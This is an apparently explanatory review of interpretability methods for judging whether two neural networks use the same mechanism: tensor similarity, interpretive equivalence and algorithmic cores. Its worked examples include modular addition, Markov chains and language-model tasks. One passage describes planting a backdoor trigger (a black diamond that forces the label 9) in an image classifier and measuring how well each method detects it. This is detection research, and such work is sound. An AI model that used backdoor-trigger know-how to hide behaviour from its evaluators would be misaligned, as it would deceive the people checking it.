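Two deeper networks can get a low score even when they compute the same function. Their full tensors are too large to write out, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrize each layer separately, in turn. But two bilinear layers can compute x1²x2² either by squaring both inputs and multiplying the results, or by multiplying the inputs and squaring the product. The published layer-by-layer formula gives these two networks a score of 0, although their outputs are identical.

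### Grokking and hidden triggers

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear layer with 64 hidden units on addition modulo 113, using 60% of the pairs. They then compared versions of the network saved at different points in training. The scores fell into three blocks, corresponding to the untrained network, the memorizing network and the final solution. The network kept changing after its validation accuracy jumped, and its frequencies settled only near the end of training.

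All of these versions came from one training run. Networks trained from different seeds would probably have low tensor similarity. Two bilinear networks that compute the ideal Fourier scores with no frequencies in common would have a tensor similarity of zero, even though both solve the task perfectly. Their logits would also be uncorrelated.

Another experiment shows the advantage of a measure that doesn't depend on data. The researchers trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelling those images 9. The network learned to classify 96% of images with the diamond as 9, while its test accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 81%. To see whether each measure detected the change, they took the average similarity between versions of the network from the same stage, before or after the diamonds were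 added, and subtracted the average similarity between versions from different stages.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond works best, but one has to know about the diamond already.

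Tensor similarity gives weight to every possible input, which is also a drawback because most of those inputs never occur. In a check on nine input distributions, it correlated above 0.9 with output similarity on eight, but only 0.61 on the ninth, where one input was always −10 and many weights had no effect on the answer.

The main limitation is that ReLU networks and ordinary transformers don't have a weight tensor of this kind. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that multiplicative versions of transformers perform comparably, but the method can't be applied to a conventional model without retraining it in another form. Even where it works, it tests whether two computations give the same function, not whether they use the same steps, which is why multiplying and subtracting squares get a perfect score.

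### Interpretive equivalence

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to tell whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying either algorithm. They define an interpretation as a simplified description of how a model solves a task, and an implementation of it as any model that fits the description. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

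The degree of equivalence between two interpretations can be measured by the distance between their sets of implementations. For each implementation in either set, one finds the distance to the closest member of the other set. The largest of these distances is the distance between the interpretations.

The definition only works at a fixed level of detail. Any model can be described as a single step from inputs to outputs, and at that level all models with the same outputs have the same interpretation. Sun and Toneva prove that if the level can be chosen freely, two models have equivalent interpretations exactly when they compute the same function. The same choice arises in modular addition, where whether the Clock and the Pizza count as the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is.

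Nobody can list all the implementations of an unknown algorithm, so the practical method makes some by altering components that don't affect the task. It then works as follows:

1. Take two variants of model 1 and one variant of model 2.
2. Check whether the activations of the model 1 variants are closer to each other than those of the first variant are to model 2's.
3. Do the same with the models' roles exchanged, and repeat with new variants.

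The distance between activations is the error left after the best linear map from one model to the other, with a limit on how much the map can stretch. The order of the units therefore doesn't matter. If p1 and p2 are the fractions of trials in which the variants of models 1 and 2, respectively, were closer to their own kind, the score, called congruity, is

1 − |p1 + p2 − 1|.

When the two models' variants are indistinguishable, p1 and p2 are both ½ and congruity is 1. When variants are always closer to other variants of the same model than to those of the other model, p1 and p2 are both 1 and congruity is 0.

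Congruity can also be perfect when the two sets of variants are easy to tell apart. Suppose the variants of model 1 are all nearly identical and sit in the middle of a widely scattered set of variants of model 2. Then p1 could be 1 and p2 could be 0, which gives a congruity of 1. Reporting both p1 and p2 would be safer.

### What the bounds establish

Sun and Toneva give two theorems to justify using activations as evidence about interpretations. Let d be the distance between the two models' activations and ε the distance between their interpretations. The upper bound is

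ε ≤ κ1 + κ2 + 2ω + d + δ1 + δ2 + Δ.

Here κ1 and κ2 are the largest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation. The two δ terms measure how far each model's activations are from being a linear function of its outputs and vice versa, Δ is an upper bound on the difference between the models' outputs, and ω is the error from using activations in place of the circuit. If implementations vary a lot, κ1 + κ2 is large and the bound is loose even when d is zero, so similar activations imply similar interpretations only if each interpretation has a narrow range of implementations.

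The lower bound is supposed to show that different activations imply different interpretations:

ε ≥ (d − δ1 − δ2 − Δ) / (r + 1),

where r limits how much a small change in the circuit can change the activations. But a lemma in the paper's appendix proves, under the same assumptions, that d is never more than δ1 + δ2 + Δ. The right-hand side is therefore never positive, and since a distance can't be negative anyway, the bound tells us nothing. The claim that activations can reveal different interpretations has to rest on the experiments.

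### Three case studies

The best evidence comes from a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for this, four based on sorting the list and two on counting or finding duplicates. For each algorithm, they trained 100 transformers, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048, to follow its steps. All 600 were at least 96% accurate.

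Congruity was high between transformers built for the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. The architectures varied widely within each algorithm, so the method must have detected more than similar architecture. However, it may work less well on networks that weren't trained to follow a particular set of steps.

The next test compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier circuit studies had found one mechanism in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with those studies. But the families also differ in training data and architecture, either of which might make their activations different. A useful control would be a task that both families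 solve in the same way. If congruity between them were still low, the method would be detecting other differences between the families rather than a difference in algorithm.

Sun and Toneva also compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and identifying a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, and no different from the average for articles and prepositions. This fits the idea that predicting some tokens depends mostly on grammar. But with a baseline of 0.48, it is hard to say how much of an algorithm the two tasks share.

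### Algorithmic cores

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for the part of a model's activations that a task depends on, then compares only that part between models. This part, called a core, is a small set of directions in activation space that is necessary and sufficient for the task.

To find it, Schiffman records a layer's activations on many inputs and calculates how strongly small changes in them would affect the relevant outputs. In matrix form, H holds the activations with their mean subtracted and J holds the sensitivities. A singular value decomposition of HJᵀ ranks directions by how much they do both. For uncorrelated coordinates, the ranking is simply spread times sensitivity:

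| Coordinate | Spread | Sensitivity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |

Principal component analysis would choose coordinate 1, which varies most but has no effect on the output. Schiffman's method chooses coordinate 2.

The ranking alone doesn't show that the directions matter, so the next step is ablation. Let P be the projection onto the core. If replacing the activation h with Ph preserves performance, the core is sufficient. If replacing it with h − Ph reduces performance to about chance, the core is necessary. Both tests apply to the core as a whole, so a single direction within it might not be necessary.

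### Cores in small transformers

Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers on sequences from a Markov chain with four states arranged in a ring. At each step the chain stays in its current state with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next one, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. The transformers reached 74.8%. Keeping only a three-dimensional core of the 64-dimensional activations left accuracy unchanged, and removing the core reduced it to 24–26%, about the 25% expected from guessing.

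The cores pointed in almost unrelated directions, at angles of 76 to 89 degrees to one another, but their contents agreed closely. Canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of variables that correlate best, gave correlations of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.93 to 0.96 for the three dimensions. In a larger comparison of 12 seeds, even random three-dimensional subspaces had correlations of 0.89 and 0.65 in the first two dimensions, so the third was more informative. Its correlation was 0.95 for the cores and 0.16 for random subspaces.

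Schiffman then fitted a matrix that predicts the core's next position from its current one. In all three models, its eigenvalues, which describe how the position rotates and shrinks over time, were 0.75 ± 0.25i and a real value between 0.48 and 0.51. The chain's own transition matrix has eigenvalues of 0.75 ± 0.25i, 0.5, and 1, the last only because probabilities sum to 1.

This is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than it looks. Suppose a core only records the current state, as one of four points that don't lie in one plane. After centring, a linear map can turn any four such points into any other four, so two such cores always correlate perfectly. The average next position also follows the chain's transition probabilities wherever the points are, so the eigenvalues match too. The experiment shows that all the models represent the current state and depend on it, but not that they process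 it in the same way.

Modular addition allows more variety between models. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53, and necessary and sufficient cores appeared when the models grokked, after about 800 passes through the data. In every model, the fitted matrix for moving from one answer to the next consisted of rotations, even though the method was not designed to look for waves. The rotations differed between models, just as key frequencies differ between separately trained networks.

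With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 over 20,000 passes, and the number of rotations approached the maximum of 26. About the same number of dimensions remained sufficient for the task, but more had to be removed to destroy performance. When Schiffman switched weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed small.

A penalty on large weights produces a larger core because spreading strength across frequencies reduces the sum of squares. If frequency k has strength α_k and contributes α_k ψ_k to the margin of the right answer, the sum of squares for a fixed total margin is smallest when each α_k is proportional to ψ_k. Every ψ_k is positive, so every frequency contributes. Two networks trained for long enough might therefore end up with the same frequencies, which would remove one obstacle to matching their units, though their phases could still differ.

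### Cores in language models

Schiffman also looked for cores in six language models (Llama-3.1, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and three sizes of GPT-2) with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. One task was to choose a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "The key to the cabinets". The score is the probability that a model favours a plural verb more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one, so 0.5 is chance.

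In each model, keeping only a single direction in a late layer was enough to score at least 0.91 at choosing the correct verb. Removing that direction lowered the score to between 0.10 and 0.24, and reversing it lowered the score to below 0.10, so the models nearly always preferred the wrong verb. The scores after removal are below chance, perhaps because the models then matched the verb to the other noun in the phrase, which had the opposite grammatical number.

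Positions along this direction correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 between GPT-2 models and at 0.62 to 0.94 when the comparison involved another family. Any two measures of singular versus plural would correlate to some extent. But these correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effect of whether each of the two nouns was singular or plural, so the models share more than that distinction.

Completing a sentence with the right name was harder to localize. A core at the last token could reverse the answer, but removing it left scores between 0.80 and 1, so the models could also produce the right name another way. Schiffman therefore extracted two cores, one at the repeated name and one at the last token, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. On new sentences and names, scores were above 0.99 when only these cores were kept, below 0.07 when either one was reversed, and 0.53 to 0.69 when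 both were removed. The last range is close to chance for only some of the models.

The link between the two cores is the strongest evidence of a shared mechanism. In each model, Schiffman fitted a matrix that predicts the core at the last token from the core at the repeated name. Schiffman then tested the matrix by replacing the activations at the repeated name's core with those from a sentence where the names' roles were exchanged. A model's own matrix explained 77% of the resulting change in the last token's core on average. A matrix from another model, translated by linear maps between the models' cores, explained 60%, and with shuffled translations it explained about 0%. This goes further than rotating one model's features into another, because it transfers a relation between two steps of the computation and tests it with an intervention.

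On this task, Schiffman finds a link shared across model families, while Sun and Toneva find that families differ. These results don't directly conflict. Schiffman didn't test Pythia, and a linear relation between two cores leaves out most of the detail of how a model gets from one to the other, so different sets of attention heads could produce the same relation.

### Different standards of sameness

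The differences between the methods are easy to see with two modular-addition networks that share no key frequencies. The table assumes that both networks compute the ideal Fourier scores and, for the tensor similarity entry, that they are also bilinear.

| Method | Networks are the same if | Result for the two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit matching | Each unit has a partner with nearly the same weights or activations | Different |
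| Tensor similarity | Their outputs are proportional for every possible input | Different, with a score of 0 |
| Interpretive equivalence | The same models implement both interpretations | Depends on the level of detail |
| Algorithmic cores | The directions they need for the task carry the same information and follow the same dynamics | Both use rotations, but different ones |

A shuffled copy of a network should count as the same by all four standards, so it can't help a researcher choose between them. The choice depends on what the comparison is for. Someone checking whether a model has acquired a hidden trigger needs to compare outputs on as many inputs as possible. Someone who wants to reuse an explanation of one model for another needs the intermediate steps to agree, but not necessarily the units.

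A researcher who wants to edit a particular head or unit in the second model still has to find it. A shared core could narrow the search, because the researcher could measure how much each head and MLP unit adds to the core in both models and match only those that contribute substantially. Ablating the matched components would then test whether the two models build the core from corresponding parts.
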